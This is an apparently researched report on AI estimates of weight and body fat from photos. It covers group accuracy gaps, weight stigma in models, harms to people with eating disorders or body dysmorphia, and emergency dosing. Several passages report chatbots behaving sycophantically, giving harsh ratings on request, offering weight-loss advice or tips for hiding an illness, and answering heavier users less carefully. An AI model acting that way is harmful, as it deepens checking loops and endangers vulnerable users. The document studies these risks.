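| White men | 2.60 | 2.97 | 5.65 | 3.74 |
| Black women | 3.19 | 3.24 | 4.85 | 3.77 |
| White women | 3.51 | 3.42 | 6.39 | 4.44 |

In every group, the errors were largest for obese people. For an obese White woman 1.70 m tall, the average error of 6.39 BMI points amounts to 18 kg. The networks' sorting of people into weight categories shows the direction of error, which these averages don't. The networks put only 60% of obese White women in the obese category, and since no category was higher, the other 40% were placed too low. The study had no underweight category, so it provides no evidence about underweight people. Noy and colleagues' whole-body estimator was least accurate for the thinnest and heaviest people.

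The body-fat study by Majmudar and colleagues does report whether estimates were too high or too low, and it found the opposite pattern. Errors are in percentage points of body fat, and a minus sign means the estimate was too low.

| Group | People | Average difference from DXA | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI under 25 | 34 | −2.23 | 2.50 |
| BMI 25 to 29.9 | 45 | −0.30 | 1.90 |
| BMI 30 or more | 55 | +0.60 | 2.16 |
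| Men | 52 | −0.17 | 1.88 |
| Women | 82 | −0.58 | 2.34 |
| White | 81 | −0.91 | 2.00 |
| Black | 32 | +0.47 | 2.72 |
| All other groups | 21 | +0.24 | 1.98 |

Shrinkage alone would have made the estimates for the slimmest participants too high. One reason they weren't may be that this network had an R² of 0.88 within each sex, which leaves little shrinkage. A woman with 25% body fat in a sample averaging 39.4% should get an estimate of about 26.7%, and another error could outweigh a pull of less than two points. The study included nobody with a BMI under 18.5, so it doesn't test the case in the worked example either.

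### Differences by sex and ethnicity

Errors were larger for women than for men in both of these studies. The face networks' errors averaged 4.10 BMI points for women and 3.63 for men. The body-fat errors were larger for women in percentage points, but slightly smaller as a share of their true body fat, at 6.1% compared with 6.8% for men, because women carry more fat on average.

A group may also have a lower error only because its members resemble each other. PhotoScan estimates total body fat and the ratio of trunk fat to hip and thigh fat. Its error on that ratio was 0.107 in a group that was 57% female and 0.085 in one that was 67% female. Zhou and Metwally (2026), in *Seeing beyond BMI*, attribute the improvement to women's ratios, which are lower and vary less. Guessing the typical ratio for everyone would also have been more accurate in the second group.

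*Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application* compared a commercial phone app with a BODPOD, a sealed chamber that works out body density from the air a person displaces, in 49 adults. The app's body-fat estimates averaged 2.2 percentage points higher than the BODPOD's. They were 3.9 points higher for the 29 women, which implies almost no average difference for the 20 men. They were 2.7 points higher for the 27 participants from racial and ethnic minorities, which implies about 1.6 for the 22 White participants. The app receives the user's sex and ethnicity as inputs, so missing information about either doesn't explain these gaps. Errors in the BODPOD's own measurements could explain part of them.

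*Evaluation of automated anthropometrics produced by smartphone-based machine learning* found that phone apps overestimated hip size for both Black and White participants, but much more for Black participants. Errors in waist size were similar for the two groups.

*Face-to-BMI* (2017) tested whether its system had learned that obesity is more common among African Americans and therefore overestimated the BMI of any Black person. The test used 2,000 pairs of people, one White and one African American, whose BMIs differed by less than one point. The system gave the White person the higher BMI in 1,085 pairs, compared with the roughly 1,000 expected from an unbiased system. The test included some training photos, which weakens it. In 2,000 pairs of a man and a woman, the system gave the woman the higher BMI 1,037 times, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

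No group had the largest errors in every study. The face networks made their smallest errors on Black men, while the body-fat study found the largest errors for Black participants. That study had 32 Black participants, so the average difference is uncertain by about 0.6 points. The systems also estimate different things, so these gaps can't be assumed to apply to an assistant.

Evidence from other populations can be even more limited. García Flores, Klünder Klünder and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Method of Body Volume and Fat Mass*, used two depth cameras to estimate the body fat of 28 adults in Mexico City. The limits of agreement with DXA were −12.7 to +12.1 kg, while participants averaged 19.6 kg of fat. The sample is too small, and the cameras too different from a phone's, to show whether ethnicity contributed to these errors.

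Age and skin tone are largely unexamined. Majmudar's participants varied widely in age, but the results are broken down only by sex, BMI and ethnicity. Racial categories are a poor substitute for skin tone, which varies widely within each category. Manichand and colleagues do not break down errors by group, and they could not have compared the sexes properly because 49% of participants identified as female, 9% as male and 42% did not say.

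### Where the differences come from

Training photos are the most obvious cause. Siddiqui's main source was MORPH-II, a collection of 55,352 mugshot-style pictures, of which 42,722 show Black people, 160 Asian people and 57 Indian people. Among the usable photos, 3,322 showed obese Black men and only 169 showed obese White women. Another common collection shows 513 male and 513 female celebrities. The men's average BMI is 25.2 and the women's is 20.9, so a network trained on it could easily learn to predict low BMIs for women.

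Balancing the numbers did not remove the gaps, however. To find out why, Siddiqui and colleagues measured the faces in 260 photos from each group. Obese Black men had faces about 20% wider relative to their height than other Black men did. For White women the difference was only 6%. If a face changes little with weight, a photo contains less information about weight, so R² is lower and shrinkage is stronger.

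The balancing may also have caused some of the gap between groups. Each group needed about 800 training photos of obese people. Most of those of White women must have come from outside MORPH-II, while those of Black men could all have come from within it, and uniform mugshots are probably easier to judge than mixed pictures from other sources.

Clothing can push estimates up or down. An estimator that measures outlines will overestimate the body size of someone in a loose shirt, but people guess lower weights for clothed people than for partly undressed people of similar weight. Errors for people who wear loose clothes for religious or cultural reasons would therefore tend to go in one direction, although it isn't clear whether an assistant would overestimate or underestimate their size.

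Lighting and background matter because software has to find the edge of the body. *Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application* cites earlier work which found that non-white backgrounds raised body-fat estimates. Low contrast between skin and background could plausibly distort estimates too, and which skin tones it affected would depend on the room's lighting and background.

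Even perfect estimates of BMI would leave some errors, because BMI only roughly predicts body fat. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) compares obesity as defined by BMI with obesity as defined by DXA scans, using DXA thresholds of 30% body fat for men and 42% for women. The two definitions disagreed for a substantial share of participants, and the disagreement differed by sex. These errors may not cancel out in large groups.

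Majmudar and colleagues describe the groups whose body fat is misjudged from BMI. Older people may have lost muscle, so they can have a normal BMI but a high proportion of fat. Athletes can have a high BMI but little fat. A muscular man who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 95 kg has a BMI of 29.3, just below the threshold for obesity, however lean he is. Body fat also differs between ethnic groups among people of the same age and BMI. An assistant that estimates BMI correctly and then comments on fatness will therefore mislead some groups more than others.

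### Bodies that the studies leave out

The BODPOD comparison and the Mexican study excluded pregnant people. An estimator trained without images of pregnant bodies would probably count a pregnant belly as fat. Majmudar excluded people with prosthetic limbs, which leaves a similar gap. Even a correct BMI is misleading for someone who has lost a leg, because the missing limb lowers their weight but not their height.

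A photo of a wheelchair user would probably fail Digital Scale's posture check. Rejecting the photo is better than confidently giving a wrong number, but the check also means the network had little chance to learn from seated bodies. An assistant without such a check will probably estimate the person's weight anyway.

García Flores and colleagues note that DXA tables cannot accommodate people over 150 kg or 198 cm, so researchers may have no reference value for the largest bodies. Majmudar's network never gives an estimate above 64% body fat.

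Researchers have tested a few tools on children, but most of the body-fat systems were trained only on adults. Zhou and colleagues trained PhotoScan on two groups with typical ages of 64 and 42. Doctors also interpret a child's BMI against those of other children of the same age and sex, so a BMI of 16, which would alarm them in an adult, may be ordinary in a seven-year-old.

### People's guesses as training data

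An assistant learns partly from what people write under photos, and people misjudge weight in a consistent way. In *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, Martynov, Garimella and West (2020) used an online job marketplace to collect 45 guesses for each of 1,682 pictures from a Reddit forum where users post their height and weight before and after a change in weight.

Even the average of the guesses for a picture was off by 15.5 kg. Most of the people shown were heavy, and the guesses averaged 13.8 kg too low. When the researchers selected pictures with a more typical spread of weights, the error fell to 8.8 kg. Asking more people did not help much beyond about 30 guesses, because the guessers shared the same tendency to overestimate light people and underestimate heavy ones.

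Martynov and colleagues describe each guesser with a simple model:

guess = α × reference value + (1 − α) × true weight + random error

The reference value is roughly what the guesser considers a normal weight, and α is the strength of the pull toward it. This gives the same line as a least-squares estimator, with 1 − α in place of R². The researchers calculated the reference values from the guesses and the true weights of the people pictured, without using the guessers' own weights, yet heavier guessers had higher reference values. Reference values were also lower for guessers in India than in the United States, and higher for younger Americans than for older ones. What looks heavy to a person therefore depends partly on where they live and on the bodies they are used to.

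Knowing the height of the person in the picture reduced the error in weight only slightly, so judging build seems to be a large part of the difficulty, at least for human guessers. Feedback after each guess reduced the error more.

The guesses were also more accurate for women than for men, possibly because the men in the pictures were heavier. *Misalignment between perceptual boundaries and weight categories reflects a new normal* asked people to sort pictures of bodies into weight categories instead. Participants recognised underweight men more accurately than underweight women, and female participants especially underestimated the weight of overweight men.

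If an estimator is trained on people's guesses, its shrinkage toward the average BMI multiplies with theirs. Suppose people's guesses retain 70% of the true distance from an average BMI of 28, and the estimator retains 70% of what is left. Its estimates then retain 49% of the true distance, so a person with a BMI of 16 gets 28 + 0.49 × (16 − 28) = 22.1, near the middle of the healthy range. People outside the AI companies don't know how much an assistant's training relies on guesses rather than measured weights.

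### Weight stigma in AI models

A person's size can also affect how models judge traits other than weight. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) showed six open vision-language models 500 artificial faces and had the models choose one word from each of 25 pairs, such as "competent" and "incompetent". The faces varied in age, sex, ethnicity and body type (thin, normal or obese). The researchers varied the order of the options and repeated each question to reduce the effect of wording and chance.

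They then calculated how often each group received the favourable word. The standard deviation of these rates across groups was 0.069 for body type, close to the 0.075 for age and about twice the figures for ethnicity (0.038) and gender (0.030). The models judged obese faces less favourably on both warmth and competence. Showing people in business clothes improved the judgements by 0.167 for obese people and 0.094 for thin people.

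The evidence is weaker for body type than for clothes. Kolli and colleagues could change one person's clothes while keeping the face the same, but their thin and obese faces belonged to different artificial people. The image generator may also have made the obese faces less attractive in other ways, which would itself be a stereotype. The test also forced a choice between two words, whereas an assistant in a normal conversation can decline to judge.

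In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested complete replies, though with written profiles instead of photos. They gave three open models 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. They asked each question both alone and with short user profiles that varied in gender, race, BMI and signs of an eating disorder. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, graded the replies for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered eating, and the researchers turned the grades into a safety score out of 100.

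Replies to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than replies to users with a high BMI in two models, and 25 points higher in the third. The gaps by gender and race were generally under five points. The questions were identical, and many showed signs of disordered eating whatever the user's size, though some extra caution towards a very thin user is reasonable because losing weight is more dangerous for them. The grader also saw the profiles, so bias in its scoring may have affected the gap. A clinician who checked a sample without seeing the questions gave the same grade in 74% of cases.

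Shrinkage could make this worse when a conversation starts with a photo. A stated BMI of 16 seems to make these models more careful. If an assistant instead estimates the same person's BMI from a photo as 19.6, it may miss that warning sign and answer as it would for anyone of ordinary weight.

### What equal accuracy would fix

If engineers made the average error the same for every group, White women would no longer get worse estimates from their faces than Black men do. But one group's estimates could still always be too high, even with the same average error as another group's. Developers can correct that separately, for example by subtracting 3.9 points from the phone app's estimates for women, if the difference holds in a larger sample.

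Neither correction removes shrinkage, because the overestimates for thin people and the underestimates for heavy people cancel within each group. A developer can undo the shrinkage by stretching the estimates away from the average. In the worked example, dividing the distance from 28 by 0.7 turns 19.6 back into 16. But this also stretches the random errors, and the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) grows by about 20%, a factor of 1 ÷ √0.7. Martynov and colleagues tried a similar correction on human guesses, and the average error on their test pictures rose from 8.65 to 10.21 kg. Much of the increase came from guessers who gave nearly the same answer every time, because the correction greatly magnified the small differences between their answers.

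A developer who has only the photo must therefore choose between smaller errors for most people and less misleading estimates for the thinnest and heaviest people. More information, such as the user's height or a photo from another angle, can reduce both problems.

More accurate estimates would not make the comments fairer. In Wang's experiment, the profiles stated the user's BMI, so the models did not have to estimate it, and heavier users still got less careful replies.

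## What can an estimate do to someone with an eating disorder or body dysmorphia?

A weight estimate, correct or not, may start hours of worry for someone with an eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder, even though many people can laugh off a wrong one.

Eating disorders are mental illnesses. People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict what they eat and fear gaining weight. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to undo the effects, which people with binge-eating disorder do not. Disordered eating is a broader term for harmful eating, dieting or compensating behaviour, whether or not it meets the criteria for an eating disorder. Body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) is an obsessive concern with a perceived flaw in appearance that others may not notice.

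For *What Are the Dangers Around AI and Body Image?*, Hastings (2025) interviewed Emily Hemendinger, a therapist at the University of Colorado who treats eating disorders and body dysmorphic disorder (BDD). Hemendinger says that people with eating disorders tend to focus on weight, size and "problem areas" such as the stomach, while people with BDD may fixate on their teeth, skin or nose, or feel ugly all over.

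Neither condition is rare. *Prevalence of eating disorders over the 2000–2018 period* (Galmiche, Déchelotte and colleagues, 2019) averaged the results of many surveys and found that 8.4% of women and 2.2% of men had had an eating disorder at some point in their lives. *Body dysmorphic disorder in different settings* (Veale, Gledhill and colleagues, 2016) estimated that 1.9% of adults in the general population have the disorder, compared with 13.2% of people seeking general cosmetic surgery. People who ask an assistant whether they look too big are probably also more likely than the general population to have one of these conditions, but there seems to be no survey of them.

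### How checking keeps the worry going

Body checking means repeatedly weighing, measuring or inspecting one's own body. Asking other people for reassurance ("Do I look big in this?") serves much the same purpose. Therapists usually describe both as part of a loop:

1. Something sets off a worry, such as a tight waistband or an unflattering photo.
2. The person checks, with a scale, a mirror, a tape measure or a question.
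3. The result brings relief or alarm.
4. Relief fades, because the check did not address the fear behind it. Alarm leads to another check, or to stricter dieting.
5. The next time the worry comes, the person checks sooner, because checking has brought relief before.

Psychologists call the last step negative reinforcement, meaning that people repeat a behaviour because it takes away something unpleasant. This can happen even when the relief is brief or doesn't come every time.

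Checking is also selective. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) is based on interviews with 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks that generative AI poses to people vulnerable to eating disorders. It cites research showing that people with these disorders tend to look at the parts of their own bodies they find ugly and the parts of other people's they find beautiful. Someone who checks this way will find new evidence for their worry about their body nearly every time.

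An assistant fits easily into step 2. Friends and relatives get tired of the question, and Hemendinger describes them eventually replying in exasperation, "I already gave you the answer to that." An assistant patiently keeps answering, in private. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) points out that chatbots are always available and agreeable, and never test a patient's beliefs against reality. The conversation can also move from the estimate to what is wrong with the person's body and how to change it.

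A bathroom scale shows nearly the same number a minute later, but an assistant may give a different estimate for the same photo because its replies are partly random. Suppose someone uploads the same photo in five new chats and the estimates vary by chance. The first estimate has a one-in-five chance of being the highest, so four times out of five at least one of the later ones will be higher. A person who is afraid of gaining weight and asks this many times to make sure will therefore usually find a reason to worry.

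### Experiments on checking and reassurance

The loop began as a clinical theory, but researchers have tested parts of it. In *An experimental analysis of body checking*, Shafran, Lee and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned healthy women to do a lot of body checking or only a little. Those who did a lot were more dissatisfied with their bodies immediately afterwards. Because the assignment was random, the result can't be explained simply by dissatisfied women choosing to check more. But the experiment measured only a brief effect, and only in healthy women.

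In *Mirror gazing in body dysmorphic disorder and healthy controls*, Windheim, Veale and Anson (2011) asked 25 people with BDD and 25 without it to look in a mirror, once briefly and once for much longer. The long session distressed both groups, but the short one raised distress only in the people with BDD.

Most of the evidence on reassurance seeking is correlational and concerns depression rather than appearance. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008) combined 38 studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between reassurance seeking and depressive symptoms. This moderate association could arise because depressed people ask for more reassurance.

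Treatment trials provide indirect support. Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues describe cognitive behaviour therapy with exposure and response prevention as the first-line treatment for BDD. Patients face situations they fear, such as going out without covering the supposed flaw, and practise not checking or asking for reassurance. In *Modular cognitive-behavioral therapy for body dysmorphic disorder*, Wilhelm, Phillips and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 36 adults to start this kind of therapy immediately or wait 12 weeks. After 12 weeks, 50% of those in therapy had improved substantially, compared with 12% of those waiting. The therapy had several other parts, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from less checking.

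Together these studies make the loop plausible, and for BDD they make it more than plausible. None of them involved an assistant.

### Too high, too low, right or reassuring

The best experimental evidence is on **estimates that are too high**. In *Effects of false weight feedback on mood, self-evaluation, and food intake in restrained and unrestrained eaters*, McFarlane, Polivy and Herman (1998) weighed participants on a scale set to read five pounds too heavy or too light. Restrained eaters (people who constantly try to limit what they eat) had lower self-esteem and a worse mood if they saw the heavier number than if they saw the lighter one, and they also ate more when the researchers then offered them food. The false number had little effect on the other participants.

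Five pounds is about 2.3 kg. Digital Scale, the estimator trained on photos from a weight-loss programme, would be off by an average of 5.7 kg for a 72 kg person, more than twice as much. An ordinary error from a photo is therefore large enough to matter to a chronic dieter. However, the participants were not patients, and they had reason to trust a scale more than a guess from a picture.

For someone with anorexia, an estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because estimators tend to give results closer to the average than a person's true weight. An estimate that wrongly falls in the healthy range can frighten a person who fears gaining weight and reassure a worried parent who sees it.

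**An estimate that is too low** did not upset the restrained eaters, but a person who is restricting food may take it as proof that the restriction is working. Winecoff and Klyman note that patients often lower their goal weight as they lose weight, so a low number can become the new standard. If an accurate scale then shows a higher weight, the difference looks like weight gain. A low estimate is also alarming to people with muscle dysmorphia, a form of BDD in which people, mostly men, believe that their bodies are too small or not muscular enough.

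**An estimate that is right** simply informs many people, but it can also keep the loop going. Cheri Levinson, a psychologist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, says that people with eating disorders often think in black and white, which makes it hard for them to question advice that sounds authoritative. Another expert they interviewed warns that people with anorexia may treat information about what is "normal" as a rule. They may then see an accurate weight as a pass or a fail. An accurate estimate can also interfere with treatment, since some clinics weigh patients without showing them the result, and some therapists ask patients not to weigh themselves between sessions.

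An accurate estimate usually doesn't address what worries someone with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD). Someone convinced that their face looks bloated, for example, won't learn anything about their face from their weight in kilograms.

**Reassurance** brings only the short relief of step 3, even though it seems the kindest of the four replies. According to Hemendinger, people with BDD tend to discount reassurance from family ("I don't believe them, because they're my mom"), and some turn to ChatGPT instead. If it tells them they look good, Hemendinger expects "diminishing returns", with people using the assistant more and more for the same effect. No study has measured this in assistants, but the clinical prediction fits the mirror experiment.

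An assistant can also give false reassurance without giving a number. Telling a dangerously thin person that they look healthy is the same mistake as overestimating their weight.

Some users ask for harsh judgment rather than reassurance. In Behounek (2026), *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?*, Hemendinger describes people who upload their picture and ask an AI to "rate me really harshly". An assistant that replies harshly is doing what the user asked, though its reply may look honest. Winecoff and Klyman cite research showing that people in distress often look for confirmation of their negative beliefs about themselves. An assistant that tends to agree with its users, a fault called sycophancy, can therefore give these people cruel replies because they asked for them.

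### Regular weighing and weighing in therapy

Daily weighing mostly doesn't harm adults who are trying to lose weight, so not every number about weight is harmful. *Daily self-weighing and adverse psychological outcomes* (Steinberg, Tate and colleagues, 2014) reports a six-month trial with 91 overweight adults. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to weigh themselves every day on a scale that sent the readings to a website, with lessons and feedback by email, and the others to wait for the program. Symptoms of depression and episodes of binge eating did not differ significantly between the groups. At the end, the people who weighed themselves were less dissatisfied with their bodies than the others, perhaps because they had lost about 6% more of their weight.

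In *What is the psychological impact of self-weighing?*, Benn, Webb and colleagues (2016) combined the research on self-weighing. They found no association with mood, attitudes to the body or disordered eating, and a small negative association with general psychological functioning. They concluded that the effects may be worse in some circumstances.

Age appears to be one of those circumstances. *Self-Weighing Throughout Adolescence and Young Adulthood* (Pacanowski, Loth and colleagues, 2015) followed about 1,900 young people in Minnesota for ten years. Young women who came to weigh themselves more often also became more worried about their weight and more depressed, and their self-esteem fell. Young men who came to weigh themselves more often became more worried about their weight, but their depression and self-esteem did not change in the same way. The study was observational, so growing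 worry may have led to more frequent weighing.

Some treatments for eating disorders include showing patients their weight. In enhanced cognitive behaviour therapy, the therapist and patient check the patient's weight together once a week, add it to a graph and discuss it. The patient learns that a single reading means little without a trend over several weeks, and agrees not to weigh themselves at other times. In *A transdiagnostic comparison of enhanced cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT-E) and interpersonal psychotherapy*, Fairburn, Bailey-Straebler and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 130 patients to this therapy or to one that focuses on relationships. After treatment, 65.5% of the first group were in remission, compared with 33.3% of the second. Weekly weighing was only one part of the therapy, but it did not stop most patients from reaching remission.

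These results count against a general rule that people must be protected from knowing their own weight. They don't support giving a photo estimate to anyone who asks, because nearly everything that made the number useful is missing. The adults in Steinberg's trial had accurate scales and a programme that put each reading in context, and such trials commonly exclude people with eating disorders. Fairburn's patients did have eating disorders, but they saw one accurate number a week with a therapist present. A user alone with an assistant can get a rough number as often as they like, and has to interpret it themselves or ask the assistant to.

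For someone who keeps asking about their body, uploading a photo is a ritual that relieves fear. In exposure therapy, patients face the fear without performing the ritual, so the upload shouldn't be called "exposure" either.

### What therapists and users report

Therapists have been describing this use of assistants since at least 2025. The BDD Foundation's *How is AI impacting those with BDD?* summarises a Rolling Stone feature in which Toni Pikoos, a clinical psychologist in Melbourne, says of her BDD clients: "It's almost coming up in every single session." She adds that clients see a chatbot as more objective because it has nothing to gain, although it often reflects their own insecurities back at them. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published therapists' accounts of patients uploading photos, and also reported referrals to helplines. In December 2026, Chatterjee and Rascoe reported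 for NPR in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* that such advice could make eating disorders worse.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, though it comes from people well placed to observe the harm. Therapists see the people who are doing badly. They are unlikely to hear from someone who uploaded a photo once, got a sensible answer and forgot about it.

Other users report benefits. For the Washington Post article *People are using ChatGPT for unsparing assessments of their looks*, Hunter (2025) interviewed people who had asked ChatGPT for blunt feedback. Ania Rucinski, who had been feeling down on herself, uploaded a photo and asked how she could look better. She valued what she called "a level of objectivity you can't get in real life". Kayla Drew asked for honest advice and got suggestions for her skin, hair, make-up and clothes. El.kz's *Am I hot or not?*, a partial reprint of the article,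 adds that Drew followed all of them and spent about $200. Drew said the same remarks from people she knew would probably have hurt her feelings.

Al-Sibai's *Women With Body Image Issues Are Asking ChatGPT Something Terrible* retells both stories much more critically and rightly objects that ChatGPT is far from objective. The women may still have got something they wanted, though. A person can act on advice about hair or clothes, and a friend may well be too polite to offer it. Neither woman is reported to have asked for her weight, and nobody has published a follow-up. Their accounts are as anecdotal as the therapists' but have the opposite selection bias, since people who feel worse after such a conversation are probably less keen to tell a newspaper about it.

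Some chatbots are made to judge people's looks. VICE's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You'll Regret It* describes LooksmaxxingGPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that scores users' attractiveness and suggests improvements, up to plastic surgery. Business Insider reported that it had held more than 700,000 conversations. The journalist Molly White found that even a man who got a fairly high score was told he was "one or two upgrades away" from the next level, and the suggested upgrades included jaw implants. A reply like that can give someone a new worry even when the score is good.

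The number of conversations shows high demand, but one person may account for many of them. Surveys have so far covered broader uses of chatbots. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share of young people who use chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five within a year. It doesn't report how many of them upload photos or ask about their bodies.

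### Tests of the assistants' replies

Researchers and campaigners have also tested chatbots directly, nearly always with text. An early case involved Tessa, a chatbot with fixed, expert-vetted replies that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people with eating disorders. According to Winecoff and Klyman, the technology provider then added generative AI without the association's knowledge, and in 2023 the association shut Tessa down because it had started giving weight-loss advice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023) sent 180 test prompts to AI tools and got harmful content about eating disorders for 41% of them overall and 23% of those sent to chatbots. Today's assistants are very different systems, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

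The work journalists cite most often comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology and Stanford University. In November 2025, the Verge's *AI chatbots are helping hide eating disorders and making deepfake 'thinspiration'* covered it as a report on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Le Chat. It described dieting advice, tips for hiding an illness, and "thinspiration", meaning images or text that push people toward an extreme body ideal. Gallagher's *AI and Teen Diet Risks* (2025) summarised it for parents. Winecoff and Klyman's paper, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, comes from the same two institutions and covers the same risks, so the report, the news coverage and the paper should count as one piece of evidence.

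Their paper sorts the risks into seven types, and an estimate from a photo could involve at least three. One is generalised health advice, which includes information about a "healthy" weight, BMI or body fat percentage. Another is reinforcing users' negative beliefs about themselves, which can happen when a reply ranks or rates them. A third is encouraging excessive attention to the body. Brittany Matheson, a psychologist at Stanford, told the researchers that she had to warn developers against relaxation exercises that mention the stomach or thighs. If such an exercise can make someone worry about their body, a comment on their waist probably can too.

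The interviews identify ways harm could happen but can't show how often it does. Winecoff and Klyman include some example conversations but did not test the assistants systematically. The experts also disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful. The paper cites a ten-day study of a chatbot for managing eating disorders. Participants valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, even though the chatbot sometimes drew their attention to weight or supported dieting.

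Two experiments from 2026 tested replies systematically. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) built 11,712 prompts by combining an ordinary or restrictive request with a context. The context was neutral, mentioned an eating disorder or made a misleading claim, such as that the question was for a friend. They sent the prompts to three small open models from 2024, and a clinician on the team rated 268 of the replies. Up to about 30% of the replies to neutral requests were unsafe, and 68.2% in risky contexts. Each of the four combinations had only about 67 rated replies, so these figures could easily be off by ten points. Clinicians would also consider any helpful answer to some of the prompts unsafe, which raises the second figure, but no model consistently refused those prompts.

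Wang and colleagues tested three newer open models on questions from an eating-disorder forum and found that the safety of the replies depended heavily on what users disclosed. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models were given only the question as when they were also given a short profile of the user. If the profile mentioned an eating disorder, the safety score rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The true scores may be lower, because the AI grader rated replies as less risky than a clinician did in 18% of cases and as more risky in only 7%.

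People with eating disorders often don't see their behaviour as an illness, so many won't mention it. A photo with the question "How much do I weigh?" contains fewer signs of illness than a forum post, where a person's slang and fears can show that they are unwell. The assistant has to guess from the person's appearance whether they may be at risk.

### Who looks ill

Eating disorders affect people of every size, age, sex and ethnicity, not just the thin, young, White women of the stereotype, so appearance is a poor guide to who has one. People with atypical anorexia, for example, restrict food severely and lose a dangerous amount of weight without becoming thin. Sharon Maxwell, an activist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, says that weight-loss advice allowed someone like her "to go undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years and then almost die". Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at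 Washington University in St. Louis, told them that clinicians are far less likely to notice an eating disorder in people from underserved groups. Transgender people also have a higher risk, and body dysmorphic disorder is almost as common in men as in women, according to Hemendinger.

The models' replies in Wang's experiment matched the stereotype. Besides the large gap by BMI, the models gave slightly safer replies to women than to men, and to White users than to Black or Asian users. When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, the replies became worse at correcting narrow ideas about who gets these illnesses but improved on every other type of risk.

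A photo could strengthen this bias, because it shows the assistant a body before the user has explained anything. A large man who asks whether he looks too big may get a diet plan, even though the same question from a very thin woman would prompt concern. Whether current assistants do this with photos is unknown.

### What nobody has measured

| Source | Kind of evidence | Did users upload photos? | Effect on users |
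|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings, Behounek | Anecdote (one therapist) | Yes | Therapist's impression |
| BDD Foundation | Anecdote (second-hand) | Not always clear | Therapist's impression |
| Hunter | Anecdote (users) | Some did | Users' own accounts |
| RAND | Survey | Not asked | Not measured |
| Winecoff and Klyman | Expert interviews, example chats | No | Not measured |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Expert testing | No | Not measured |
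| Pucci and colleagues | Experiment on models | No | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Experiment on models | No | Not measured |

The sources are also less independent than they look. Hemendinger is the therapist in both interviews and a co-author of Pucci's experiment. Fitzsimmons-Craft is one of Winecoff and Klyman's experts and a co-author of Wang's paper, which scores replies on Winecoff and Klyman's seven types of risk.

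None of these studies isolates the effect of an estimate from a photo. To do that, researchers would have to give similar users replies to the same kind of photo, some with a number and some without, then record how distressed the users were and how often they checked again over the following days. They could hardly do this with acutely ill patients, but people who diet a lot could take part with proper screening and support. The closest experiment is still McFarlane's 1998 study with a false scale.

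## When does a photo estimate serve a medical purpose?

Hospitals, pharmacies and health researchers also estimate weight and body fat from images, usually because something prevents an ordinary measurement. An error of 5 kg may be harmless in one of these settings and dangerous in another, so whether a tool is accurate enough depends on what the estimate is for and what people would use instead. The strongest case for a photo estimate is an unconscious patient who needs a drug within minutes. For most other uses, a scale, a tape measure or a blood test is better, and nobody has shown that a general assistant is accurate enough for any of these uses.

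### Drug doses in an emergency

The dose of alteplase, a drug that dissolves the clots that cause many strokes, has to match the patient's weight. Genentech's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the US label, sets the dose at 0.9 mg per kilogram, with a maximum of 90 mg. Product information from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, gives the same dose and maximum.

A patient who weighs 80 kg should therefore get 0.9 × 80 = 72 mg. If a doctor judges the patient 15% too light, at 68 kg, the dose is only 61 mg and may fail to dissolve the clot. If the estimate is 15% too heavy, at 92 kg, the dose is 83 mg, or 1.04 mg per kilogram of actual weight. According to the label, an early study suggested that doses above 0.9 mg per kilogram may lead to more bleeding in the brain. Even at the correct dose, 6.4% of the patients on alteplase in two trials had a brain bleed with symptoms within 36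 hours, compared with 0.6% of those on a placebo.

The effect of an error on the dose depends on the patient's weight as well as the size of the error. Everyone who weighs 100 kg or more gets the maximum of 90 mg, so a 130 kg patient whose weight the doctor estimates at 110 kg still gets the right dose. A newer drug, tenecteplase, is dosed in steps. PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Tnkase* lists 20 mg for patients from 70 kg to just under 80 kg, and 22.5 mg for the next 10 kg. Mistaking 75 kg for 79 kg doesn't change the dose, but an 80 kg patient judged to be 68 kg would get 17.5 mg, which is two steps lower and 22% too little. SUNY Downstate's *Tenecteplase education pharmacy update* (2025) shows that this New York hospital already prefers tenecteplase for stroke.

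*Weight Estimation for Drug Dose Calculations in the Prehospital Setting* describes a rough standard among emergency researchers that 70% of weight estimates should be within 10% of the true weight and 95% within 20%. Guessing by eye falls far short. In *Accuracy of height and weight estimation by critical care staff*, 30 staff members made 330 guesses, and only 38% were within 10%. More than half were too low by more than 10%, and the worst was too low by 49%.

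Asking the patient works much better. Wells, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *The accuracy of total body weight estimation in adults*, combined 42 studies and found that 88.7% of patients' own estimates were within 10% of the true weight, compared with 75.0% of relatives' estimates and 77.5% of estimates from the Lorenz method, a formula that uses tape measurements of the waist and hips. But the sickest patients often can't answer. Galoustian (2024), in *FAU Study Examines Accuracy of Adult Body Weight Estimates in the ED*, reports that 70 to 85% of patients in some studies were too confused or unresponsive to give a weight. Self-estimates were also less accurate for obese and underweight patients.

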